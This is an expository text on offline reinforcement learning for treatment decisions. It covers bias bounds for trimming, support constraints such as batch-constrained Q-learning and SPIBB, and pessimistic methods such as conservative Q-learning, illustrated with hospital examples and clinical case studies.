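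Their data covered 545 workers from 1980 to 1983, some of whom had almost no chance of being in a union in a given year. The researchers compared an intervention that pushed workers towards membership every year with one that pushed them away from it. The share of workers in a union differed by an average of 92 percentage points between the two, so the comparison was close to one between always and never being in a union. Log wages in 1983 were 0.059 higher under the first intervention (95% interval 0.019 to 0.098), which means wages were roughly 6% higher. The researchers caution that workers may have differed in ways the data did not record.

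A flip intervention early in a sequence also changes what happens later, including how likely people are to receive further treatment. Its effect therefore combines several influences and isn't a direct comparison of "always treat" with "never treat" in a fixed group of patients. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (McClean and Díaz, 2025) defines a different estimate that isolates this comparison. It weights each patient by the propensities they would have had under both treatment histories. Nobody can live through both histories, so no hospital could carry out the corresponding policy and no experiment could test the result. The estimate can also come out as zero despite a real effect if the two histories lead patients to conditions that do not overlap. The flip intervention seems more useful for deciding how to treat patients, because a hospital could try it.

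### Bounding the bias from trimming

Many analysts trim their data but still want to know the effect for everyone. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, estimate how wrong the trimmed result could be for that purpose. They split the average effect into the contribution of cases with enough overlap and the contribution of the rest:

τ = τ₊ + τ₋.

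The interval for τ₊ is an ordinary doubly robust confidence interval. The interval for τ₋ holds even in the worst case among all patterns of outcomes that fit the data and change smoothly with the patients' features. Smoothness here means that the average outcomes of two cases under the same action differ by at most L times the distance between the cases. This assumption can also bound the value of whole policies.

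The larger L is, the more the dropped cases can differ from well-supported cases nearby, and the less the analyst can infer about them from those cases. Ma and colleagues increase L until the conclusion no longer holds, so the analyst doesn't have to commit to one value. They then compare the L at which the conclusion fails with how quickly a fitted model's predictions change among the well-supported cases. If a modest L overturns a finding, the finding depends heavily on what happened in the dropped cases.

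The researchers tested the approach on data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. In a random subsample of 539 people, those given one version of the offer spent about 18% less time out of work than those given another (a difference of −0.2 in the logarithm of time). The researchers then simulated logs with poor overlap by giving the most extreme propensities to people with the largest or smallest predicted effects. Trimming these data at the cutoff that produced the shortest interval often gave an interval that excluded the true effect for the whole group. The problem got worse as the poorly supported group grew. The worst-case intervals for the dropped cases were wider but much more reliable.

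To get an interval for the whole effect, the analyst can calculate each of the two intervals at 97.5% confidence, then add the two lower ends to get the new lower end and the two upper ends to get the new upper end. The combined interval has at least 95% confidence if the smoothness assumption is right and the ordinary interval for the well-supported cases is valid. When few cases lack overlap, it is shorter than an interval that applies the worst-case method to everyone, but this advantage shrinks as more cases lack overlap.

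The comparison that helps an analyst judge L works only if the remaining cases vary. In the running example, they are all mild, so they don't show how quickly survival changes with severity, and the analyst would have to take L from medical knowledge. A value large enough to allow for the true 30% survival of untreated severe patients might also allow for survival rates at which leaving them untreated would be better.

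## Support constraints: limiting the policy to actions people took

Trimming and overlap weighting change which cases a policy learns from, but they leave the policy free to choose any action in any case. A support constraint limits the policy to actions that the log supports in each kind of case, and the same limit usually applies to the value estimates behind its choices. Researchers define support in different ways, and these definitions can lead to opposite decisions from the same log.

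### A cutoff on the propensity

After their robot experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning. For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, a model trained to imitate the logged actions generates several candidates. A second model adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value.

The method is simpler when there is a fixed list of actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a version that allows an action only if its estimated propensity is large enough relative to that of the most common action:

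μ̂(a|s) / max_b μ̂(b|s) > τ.

Q-learning then works as before, except that its update takes the maximum over only the allowed actions. A threshold τ of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold close to 1 allows little except the most common action, so the policy imitates the log. The researchers set τ to 0.3.

In the running example, the ratio for leaving a severe patient untreated is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, so the constraint removes that option. This also corrects the decision a day earlier, when doctors could operate or wait. Waiting now has a value of 0.60, from treating the patient the next day, instead of 0.75, so the policy correctly prefers the operation at 0.65. For mild patients the ratio is 1, and the policy can choose freely. The same threshold would have removed a typical rare recommendation in the audit of the AI Clinician, where clinicians chose the recommended action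 1.5% of the time and their most common action 35.7% of the time, a ratio of 0.04.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if an action taken in a given situation always has the same result, a batch-constrained policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any situation in the log. A single record is then enough to show what the action does in that situation. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, so the guarantee does not apply to medicine.

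This method did best in the Atari tests, but on most games it did only as well as the policy that produced the log would have done without its deliberate random moves. The researchers describe this as closer to robust imitation than to real improvement.

### A minimum count with the human baseline as fallback

An action with a propensity of 1% could have 4 records in the log or 4,000. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) therefore bases its constraint on counts. Its method, SPIBB, starts from a baseline policy, normally the one that produced the log. If the log contains fewer than N_min examples of an action in some situation, the new policy must give that action its baseline probability. The remaining probability goes to the best action with at least N_min examples.

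The value update follows the same rule. Let B be the set of poorly recorded actions in the next situation s′. The target for a logged step is

r + γ [ Σ_{a′∈B} μ(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) + (1 − Σ_{a′∈B} μ(a′|s′)) × max_{a′∉B} Q(s′, a′) ].

Poorly recorded actions still contribute to the estimate, but only in proportion to how often people took them. They can never be the maximum.

The four untreated severe patients fall short of a threshold of 10, so non-treatment stays at its baseline probability of 1%, however good its record looks, and treatment receives the other 99%. The estimated value of reaching the severe state is 0.01 × 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.60, of which the lucky result adds only 0.0015. The policy again recommends operating on the first day.

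The method keeps the 1% even if non-treatment is harmful. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a poorly recorded action but not raise it. If three of the four untreated severe patients had died, the variant would stop leaving such patients untreated. Three survived, so it would also keep the 1%. The variant has no safety proof, but it was usually the safer of the two in their experiments.

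The proof for the main method requires far more data than anyone has. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the bound to give the count needed for a chosen tolerance ζ and error probability δ:

N_min = [32 V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. One of Laroche and colleagues' test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.95. For a tolerance of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, the formula gives a threshold of about 33 million records for each move in each square, but the researchers used thresholds such as 10 and 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) also used 10, which was the best compromise in its experiments.

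The case for small thresholds is therefore experimental. On the grid, a move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured both the average performance of the resulting policies and the performance of the worst 1%. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The baseline made some moves so rarely that even a large log contained them only once or twice, and the learned policies relied on those chance results. SPIBB's worst policies did at least as well as the baseline, except with low thresholds on the smallest datasets, where they sometimes fell slightly below it.

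Another experiment used a simulated helicopter, where no two situations are identical, so SPIBB replaced exact counts with a sum over nearby logged cases, weighted by similarity. Ordinary deep Q-learning did worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of at least 8, SPIBB improved on the baseline both on average and in the worst tenth of runs.

### Staying within the support or copying frequencies

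A policy can stay within the log's support without choosing each action as often as people did. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines a support constraint as a rule that a policy gives zero probability to any action whose propensity is below a cutoff ε. The policy may give any probability to the other actions. The paper contrasts this rule with methods that keep the policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's. If people chose almost at random, a policy trained with those methods must also act almost at random, even when the best action is clear from the log.

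A common way to keep probabilities close is to subtract a penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. If the penalty is c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the behaviour policy, the best policy for a single decision is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/c).

Suppose doctors prescribed a drug to only 5% of 10,000 similar patients with the same disease, and there is no confounding. Of those 500 patients, 80% survived, compared with 60% of the others. The drug is uncommon, but 500 records are plenty to estimate its effect. The table shows how often different rules would choose the drug, and how often they would leave severe patients in the running example untreated.

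| Rule | Gives the well-recorded drug | Leaves severe patients untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity of at least 2% | 100% | 0% |
| At least 10 records, otherwise baseline | 100% | 1% |
| Propensity ratio above 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty with c = 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Penalty with c = 0.02 | 99.9% | 95% |

With the stronger penalty, survival in the drug example would be about 66% instead of 80%. Weakening the penalty fixes this but also lets the four lucky patients determine treatment for almost everyone who is severely ill. The penalty depends on the propensity and the estimated value, and neither reflects how many records the estimate is based on. The ratio rule has a similar weakness, since it excludes the drug whether the log contains 5 records of it or 500. A fixed propensity cutoff happens to work here, but it would also allow the drug if the log had only 100 patients and five of them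 had taken it.

Kumar and colleagues derive a bound that describes the choice between a strict and a loose constraint. Let Π be the set of allowed policies and δ a limit on the error of each value update. In the long run, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

[γ/(1 − γ)²] × [ C(Π) × E_μ[max_{π∈Π} E_π δ] + ((1 − γ)/γ) × α(Π) ].

C(Π) multiplies the update errors, and it grows as the policies allowed in Π reach situations that are rarer in the log. α(Π) measures the performance lost because Π may exclude the best policy. Allowing more actions raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). Pure imitation keeps C(Π) small but can make α(Π) large.

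Their algorithm, BEAR, applies the idea approximately because the true propensities are unknown. It samples actions from the new policy and from the logged behaviour, and keeps a distance between the two samples, called maximum mean discrepancy, below a tolerance. It also fits several value models and generally uses the lowest estimate. The distance reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so BEAR still restricts how often the policy takes each action to some extent. In simulated robot tasks, BEAR did better than batch-constrained Q-learning when the data came from a mediocre policy, which the researchers attribute to the older method's stricter constraint. Their criticism concerns the continuous-action version of batch-constrained Q-learning, since the version with a ratio threshold lets a policy always choose any action that passes the threshold.

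### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids the question of which actions to allow, because it never computes a value for an action outside the log during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) starts from a simple way to value what people already do, which is to use the next action in the log in place of the maximum. This gives the average value of people's choices. To estimate the best choice instead, the method fits a separate value V(s) for each situation by minimising

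|τ − 1{u < 0}| × u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s),

over the logged actions. This is called expectile regression, and its τ is unrelated to the ratio threshold. With τ = 0.5, overestimates and underestimates count equally and V(s) is the average. A higher τ penalises V(s) more for being too low, so it moves towards the best logged action. Rawat describes 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and avoiding the noise in a finite sample.

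For severe patients, the log has 396 cases with an estimated value of 0.60 and 4 with a value of 0.75. The fitted V is the point where the weighted gaps on the two sides cancel:

τ × 4 × (0.75 − V) = (1 − τ) × 396 × (V − 0.60).

With τ = 0.7, V is about 0.603, and the policy chooses the operation, which has a value of 0.65. With τ = 0.99, V is 0.675, and waiting looks better again. So when τ is high, a few lucky records can still mislead a policy that learns only from logged actions. But a lower τ can make the value too low. In the drug example, τ = 0.7 gives a value of about 0.62, although 80% of the patients who received the drug survived.

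*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes the usual next step, which is to obtain a policy by imitating the logged actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). As β increases from near zero, the policy shifts from reproducing the behaviour policy toward choosing the action with the highest value. For a single decision, the result has the same form as the penalised policy above, with β = 1/c. With β = 10, this policy would leave about 4% of severe patients untreated and give the good drug to 28% of the patients who could benefit.

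### Restricting actions, filling in rewards or restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle actions that people never took. The first removes those actions from the policy's choices. The second keeps them but fills in a reward, either the worst possible one or a regression model's prediction. The third sets a limit, κ, on the policy's support divergence, which is the overall share of its decisions that go to those actions. The average importance weight falls as this share rises, so the learner can apply the limit by keeping the average weight close to one. In practice, it adds a constant to every reward and adjusts the constant until the policy meets the limit.

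The researchers used two datasets. In CIFAR10, the action was to choose one of ten labels for an image, and the reward was 1 for the right label. The other dataset had 28 numbers for each credit-card transaction. They used 20 of these to describe the case and the other eight as the rewards for eight possible actions. They varied the share of unsupported actions and averaged results over five runs.

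Removing unsupported actions worked poorly and improved least with more data. The researchers suspect that it often removed the best action. Assuming the worst reward for those actions usually worked better, and predicting their reward with a regression model tended to work better still. Only restricting the policy and doubly robust learning performed well on both datasets. Every method that relied on the regression model did much worse when the model was less accurate. Restricting the policy was unaffected because it doesn't use a regression model.

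On the images, accuracy with a restricted policy fell only from about 88% to 85% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. The policy that produced the log was 57% accurate. The researchers recommend restricting the policy, partly because this takes less computation than removing unsupported actions. Removing them requires the old policy's propensities for every new case, which takes a lot of computation after several rounds of retraining.

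Their tests favor methods that generalise. A network trained on many pictures for which the label "horse" was correct can often apply it correctly to a picture for which that label was missing from the log. A model trained on untreated mild patients has much less basis for predictions about severe ones. The image rewards also had no randomness, and every action left in the log had a propensity of at least 1%, so the comparison provides little evidence about rare actions with lucky results.

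A limit on the whole policy can also allow it to concentrate risk on a few patients. Suppose the hospital treats every severe patient and κ is 5%. Severe patients are 40% of the total, so a policy could leave one in eight of them untreated and stay within the limit. With the original log, the support divergence is zero, so the limit has no effect.

### Heart-lung support for children

In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues applied a count constraint to records of 78 children, with about 80 hours of data per child. ECMO is life support in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood and can take over the heart's work. Each hour, the policy chose whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four settings, such as blood flow and oxygen concentration. The reward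 combined changes in the child's vital signs and blood tests with a score for brain injury.

The researchers grouped the children's hourly conditions into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians had made each choice in each cluster. They then applied the SPIBB update with thresholds of 5, 10 and 15, using the clinicians' frequencies for any choice whose count was below the threshold. They compared the results with unconstrained learning and with a separate model that imitated clinicians.

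| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| Threshold of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Threshold of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Threshold of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

With a threshold of 5, disagreement was 71% lower than under unconstrained learning, and the estimated value was 1.28 higher than for imitation. The constraint forces the policy back to the clinicians' choices wherever data are sparse, so the drop in disagreement shows that it worked as designed, but does not show that the remaining changes are safe.

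The value gain was estimated only with fitted Q-evaluation, which also gave by far the best score to the unconstrained policy that the researchers distrust. If the method overrates that policy's poorly supported actions, it may also overrate the less extreme changes that the constraint allows. The imitation model also differed from the frequencies used as the fallback, so part of the 1.28 could reflect that difference.

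A threshold of 5 may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Each policy learned from data on two-thirds of the children, roughly 4,200 hours in total, or about 42 per cluster. Clinicians left the settings unchanged most of the time, so many clusters probably contained only a few changes in each direction. Five such records could come from one child on one day, so counting children instead of hours would be a stricter test. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say the method needs validation at several hospitals and direct review by clinicians before any clinical use.

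### A daily decision on diuretics

Constraints are easier to satisfy when there are few options and many patients. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied 36,570 Michigan hospital stays in which patients needed extra oxygen. Each day, the policy decided whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. The researchers combined batch-constrained Q-learning with a penalty for uncertain actions. They also left the decision to clinicians for any patient state in which neither choice had much estimated effect on the outcome.

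The final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states and recommended their majority choice in 22. In the other two, it always recommended the drug, which clinicians had given 34% and 35% of the time. The test data alone included 454 and 568 treated patient-days in these two states, far more support than the AI Clinician's rarest recommendations had.

Among 6,805 later stays kept for testing, estimated mortality after reweighting was 5.7% under the policy, compared with 6.2% under the clinicians. The 95% interval for the reduction was −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. For the 2,152 stays that included one of the two divergent states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy, compared with 3.8% under the clinicians, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 points. The effective sample size was about 3,168 for the full test set and 550 for this subset. Without the rule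 of deferring to clinicians, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data.

Good support does not rule out confounding. Patients in the two divergent states were older than average and had mild kidney problems, which may have made doctors reluctant to give a diuretic. If doctors gave it mainly to patients who looked stronger in ways missing from the record, the drug would appear to save lives. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for prospective testing.

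### Wrong models, arbitrary groups and lucky runs

A propensity cutoff depends on the model of what people do. Suppose the analyst's model leaves out severity. Doctors left 304 of the 1,000 patients untreated, so the model gives every patient about a 30% chance of going untreated and a 70% chance of being treated. The ratio of the two is 0.304/0.696, or 0.44, which is above the threshold of 0.3. The constraint would then allow non-treatment for severe patients, which it should block.

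Counts depend on how the analyst groups cases. If mild and severe patients share a group, non-treatment has 304 records and easily passes a threshold of 10. If the analyst instead divides the 600 mild patients into 40 groups of 15, most groups will have only seven or eight patients for each option, which is below the threshold. The policy can then do little except copy the doctors, although the log has 300 mild patients for each option. In the diuretic study, performance varied considerably with the data used to define the states, so the researchers chose the grouping by comparing results over ten splits of the data.

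The policy also depends on how actions are grouped. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, returned to the sepsis problem with its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Standard batch-constrained Q-learning almost never recommended more than 500 ml of fluid, although clinicians often gave more to critically ill patients. They then assumed that the value of a combination is the sum of a fluid part and a vasopressor part. This reduces the number of values to estimate in each state from 25 to 9, and makes it possible to use data from more common combinations to estimate the value of a rare one. The resulting policy recommended larger fluid volumes more often, as clinicians did.

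In a simulator, the additive method also did better than the standard one when the log never contained the best combination of treatments. But it can fail if two drugs interact, for instance if each raises blood pressure alone but together they lower it. With large samples, the error from ignoring interactions eventually outweighed the method's benefit. Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, allow for some of these interactions and report more efficient learning on the sepsis data.

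Even with the right groups, a low threshold allows actions that did well by chance in a few cases. The AI Clinician required at least five observations of an action but still recommended some that clinicians rarely took. The table shows how often a worse option would appear to beat a 60% survival rate by chance, depending on its true survival rate.

| Patients who received the option | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
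|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 50 | Below 0.01% | 6% |

A threshold of 10 prevents most large errors for a single option. But a policy with hundreds of states and 25 actions requires thousands of such comparisons, and moderately harmful options would often pass. With a hard threshold, once an action passes, an estimate from 10 patients is considered as reliable as one from 10,000.

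### Actions that people wrongly avoided

A support constraint also preserves people's mistakes. If doctors avoid a good treatment because of habit or a mistaken guideline, a constrained policy will avoid it too. *ALPACA* (Brady and Yeh, 2026), a paper on Alzheimer's disease, objects that the constraint limits a policy's ability to go beyond historical practice. It instead trains policies in a simulator, built from the records of 1,905 people, that models how the disease progresses under 17 classes of medication.

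But a simulator trained on a log has the same gaps as the log. Brady and Yeh tested the simulator's forecasts using the medications patients had taken, which doesn't show how accurate it is for combinations nobody took. The simulator stops when a patient's predicted condition becomes unusual, but its prediction for an unfamiliar treatment can look normal and still be wrong.

Defenders of the constraint reply that a log without examples of an action gives no reason to recommend it. Laroche and colleagues say their method relies on the baseline whenever it lacks enough evidence to justify a change. People also tend to avoid actions for good reasons. A variant that is allowed to lower the probability of rarely recorded actions did better than the main method when the log came from a sensible baseline, and slightly worse when it came from random choices. The researchers reason that a sensible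 baseline tends to take better-than-average actions, so how often it took an action is some evidence of how good the action is.

This reply is convincing when the people in the log were competent, but less so otherwise. In tests on randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning performed better than SPIBB on small datasets and was also safer, because almost any change to the baseline was an improvement.

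SPIBB also allows later learning, because it keeps rare actions at their baseline probability. A hospital that followed it would continue to leave about 4 severe patients untreated per 1,000 admissions. After about 2,500 admissions, the log would contain 10 such patients, the original four and six new ones. About two of the six would be expected to survive. With the three earlier survivors, that makes about 5 in 10, and the apparent advantage of non-treatment would probably have disappeared. Batch-constrained Q-learning removes the option completely, so if its policy made every decision, the hospital would collect no further evidence about non-treatment. Where a law or protocol has kept an action's propensity at zero, neither method can produce evidence about that action, and someone would have to run a trial or change the rule.

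## Pessimism: ranking actions by a lower bound on their value

Pessimism replaces the count threshold with a deduction that shrinks as records accumulate. The developer estimates the value of each action or policy, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and picks the one with the highest remaining value. A rarely tried action can still be chosen, but only if its estimated value is high enough to offset its larger deduction.

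### The deduction for four patients

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple deduction for outcomes between 0 and 1. If n patients received an action and their average outcome was m̂, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is no lower than

m̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, start from the two-sided version, which has 2/δ in place of 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the severe patients in the running example give these bounds:

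| Severe patients | Number | Observed survival | Deduction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 396 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Untreated | 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The pessimistic rule recommends treatment. It would even if all four untreated patients had survived, because the lower bound for non-treatment would be only 0.39. If untreated patients survived at a rate of 75%, the log would need to include about 34 of them for the rule to recommend non-treatment.

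A treatment that few patients received does much better under this rule when the log still contains many records of it. In the earlier example of a good drug that only 5% of patients received, the lower bounds are 0.75 with the drug and 0.59 without it, so the rule picks the drug.

The same deduction would have changed the AI Clinician's recommendation for the stable patients in Ji and colleagues' audit. The action with six survivors out of six patients has a lower bound of 0.50, while the action with 148 out of 161 has a lower bound of 0.82. The AI Clinician's developers used a lower bound only to choose among 500 finished policies. Within each policy, the algorithm had already picked the actions with the highest estimates.

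### Why the log need cover only one good policy

Let V̂(π) be the estimated value of a policy and R(π) the allowance for its uncertainty. Suppose the allowances are large enough that |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ R(π) for every candidate policy. Let π* be the best candidate and π̂ the one with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*).

The first step holds because the true value of the chosen policy is at least its lower bound. The second holds because the rule chose the policy with the highest lower bound. The third holds because the estimate for the best policy is too low by at most R(π*). This proof comes from *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022).

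The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best policy, however poorly the log covers the other candidates. If the developer instead picks the policy with the highest estimate, the loss is at most R(π*) + R(π̂). The second term can be very large, because the policy with the highest estimate tends to be one with a large error.

Theorists call this weaker requirement single-policy coverage. One common measure compares how often a policy would produce each pair of situation and action with how often the log contains it:

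C(π) = max over s and a of d^π(s, a) / d^log(s, a).

In the running example, a policy that treats everyone has a largest ratio of 2, which occurs for the mild patients, while a policy that leaves severe patients untreated has a largest ratio of 100. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that if the ratio is infinite for the best policy, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

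The guarantee also holds with any other candidate in place of π*. If the doctors' own policy is a candidate, the learned policy can be worse than theirs by at most twice the allowance for uncertainty about theirs. That allowance is usually small, since the log consists of their decisions. But if non-treatment really were best for severe patients, the allowance for it would be 0.61, and the resulting bound on the loss, 1.22, would be too large to be useful.

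The allowances must also hold for all candidates at once, so they grow with the number of comparisons. The AI Clinician had 750 states and 25 actions, or up to 18,750 state-action pairs. If a 5% chance of error were divided equally among them, the allowance for an action with six records would be more than 1, and the lower bound on its survival rate would be below zero even if all six patients had survived.

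### Deductions at every step

Pessimistic value iteration applies the deduction to sequences of decisions. Jin, Yang and Wang introduced it in 2021, and Steier credits them and Shi and colleagues with developing pessimistic methods whose guarantees depend on coverage. In its simplest form, the method estimates average rewards r̂ and transition probabilities P̂ from the log, then works backwards from the last decision:

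Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) V̂(s′) − b(s, a), where V̂(s) = max_a Q̂(s, a).

The deduction b(s, a) shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records.

For patients whose doctors could operate or wait, the calculation starts with the severe state on the second day. Its value is now 0.54, from treatment, instead of the inflated 0.75. All 400 patients whose doctors waited reached that state, so a further deduction of 0.06 gives waiting a value of 0.48. If another 400 patients had the operation and 65% survived, the same deduction gives the operation a value of 0.59, and the method correctly recommends it.

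The deductions add up over the steps of a plan. Waiting and then treating has a true value of 0.60, but the deductions over its two steps total 0.12. A long treatment plan can lose so much that a worse but shorter plan ranks above it.

### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records is impossible when every patient is different, so conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the pessimism into the training of a neural network. A common form of its loss, which Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, is

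α × E[ ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_log) ] + ½ E[ (Q(s, a_log) − y)² ].

Here a_log is the action in the log and y is the usual Q-learning target. The second part of the loss is ordinary Q-learning. Minimising the first part pushes down the values of all actions, especially those with the highest values, and pushes up the value of the logged action. If people rarely took an action whose value the network overestimates, training often pushes that value down and rarely pushes it up.

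For a single decision, if the model stores a separate value for each action, the size of the deduction follows from setting the slope of the loss to zero:

α(ρ(a) − μ(a)) + μ(a)(Q(a) − y(a)) = 0, so Q(a) = y(a) − α(ρ(a)/μ(a) − 1),

where ρ(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b). Like the earlier penalty for leaving the behaviour policy, the deduction depends on the propensity μ but not on the number of records. The table gives the resulting values for the severe patients and for the drug example.

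| α | Severe, untreated | Severe, treated | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.92 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Only the middle penalty leads to the correct decision in both cases. With the smallest penalty, the lucky result still ranks first, and the largest penalty leads to rejecting a drug that 500 patients had taken. The method also estimates the values of common actions as slightly above their observed averages, so it does not produce a lower bound for each action separately.

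The theory for models that approximate values is recent. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give what they describe as the first analysis of how much data conservative Q-learning needs in that setting. They also show that good coverage of the best policy is not always enough. In their counterexample, the first move leads to one of two groups of situations, and the best achievable value is the same in both. The logged action achieves that value in one group, but the other requires a choice between two actions nobody had tried.

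A learner could know the best possible values almost exactly and still not know which first move is safe. The number of records it needs grows at least as fast as

(1/ε) × min(√|S|, 1/Δ²),

where ε is the acceptable loss, |S| the number of situations and Δ the gap in value between the best action and the next best. The short proof above remains valid, but in such a problem no small allowance for the best policy can be justified without that much data.

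### Pessimistic Policy Learning

Jin, Ren and colleagues avoid a model of values as the basis of their guarantee. Their method, Pessimistic Policy Learning, compares whole policies for a single decision. It computes a doubly robust estimate for each policy and subtracts β × U(π), where U is the largest of three measures of uncertainty. The main one in a large log is

(1/n) √( Σᵢ 1/μ(π(Xᵢ)|Xᵢ) ),

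which grows when a policy chooses actions with small propensities.

In the running example, one policy treats everyone and another treats only the mild patients. Treating only the mild patients appears to raise survival by 15 percentage points among the severe patients, who make up 40% of the total, and so by 6 points overall. U is 0.203 for that policy and 0.040 for treating everyone, so treating everyone ranks higher for any β above about 0.37.

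The researchers prove that, for a sufficiently large β, the loss is at most 2βU(π*) with probability at least 1 − δ. If every action of the best policy has a propensity of at least C, the loss shrinks roughly as √(d/(Cn)), where d measures the complexity of the set of candidate policies. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

As with the thresholds for safe policy improvement, the constants are far too large for practical use. For the four policies that make one choice for mild patients and one for severe patients, with δ = 0.05, the theorem requires a β of about 67. At 1,000 patients, the bound on the loss is above 1. A hospital would need around 5 million patients for the theorem to guarantee that the loss is at most 10 percentage points.

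Jin and colleagues therefore choose β by cross-validation, training on part of the log and scoring the policy on the rest. The score is the ordinary estimate with no penalty subtracted, so a lucky result in the validation data can still favor too small a penalty.

Their simplest simulations had five actions. When the best action made up 90% of the log, choosing the action with the highest average often missed it because the estimates for rare actions were noisy, and the pessimistic rule did better. When the best action made up only 10% of the log and the second best 80%, both rules missed the best action, but the pessimistic rule reliably found the second best. When all the actions had the same number of records, the two rules performed about equally.

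The researchers then turned 33 public classification datasets into decision problems where each action was a choice of label. The pessimistic method outperformed the ordinary one on many of them. Its advantage was larger when the propensities of some actions could become very small, and the two methods performed similarly when the researchers kept all propensities relatively high. A learning algorithm made the logged choices in these tests, so the researchers knew every propensity exactly.

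### The problem of estimated propensities

Nobody knows the propensities in a log of human decisions, yet Pessimistic Policy Learning uses them in both the estimated value and the deduction. With the earlier propensity model that left out severity, U for the policy that leaves severe patients untreated falls from 0.203 to 0.047, close to the 0.038 for treating everyone. The extra deduction for leaving severe patients untreated has almost disappeared, although the log still contains only four relevant patients.

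Even a correct propensity model leaves much uncertainty. If 4 of 400 patients went untreated, the true propensity for no treatment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%, and the importance weight anywhere from roughly 40 to 370. Standard theory shows that errors in estimated propensities become negligible in large samples, but it assumes that every action has some minimum propensity, which Pessimistic Policy Learning aims to avoid assuming. Jin and colleagues leave the extension to estimated propensities as an open problem and expect it to be difficult.

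*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the method to goals such as improving the worst outcomes instead of the average, but it still assumes known propensities. It also handles missing actions better. The original method gives a policy a value of minus infinity if the policy's action had a propensity of zero for even one logged patient. The newer version can instead assign the worst possible outcome to such patients, so a policy can still be chosen despite a few such cases.

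For human logs, the guarantee is a reason to prefer well-covered policies, but it does not reliably quantify the possible loss. Pessimistic value iteration has an advantage when patients fall into a manageable number of groups, because it uses counts and does not require propensities. The log must still record every confounder.

### Why not simply choose the best estimate?

In 2021, Xiao and colleagues raised a basic objection to pessimism by showing that neutral and optimistic rules can do as well as pessimistic ones, by the usual worst-case standard, when choosing among a fixed set of actions. A neutral rule picks the action with the highest estimated value, and an optimistic rule adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate instead of subtracting it. Jin and colleagues also note that picking the highest estimate achieves essentially the best possible worst-case rate if every action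 has a minimum propensity.

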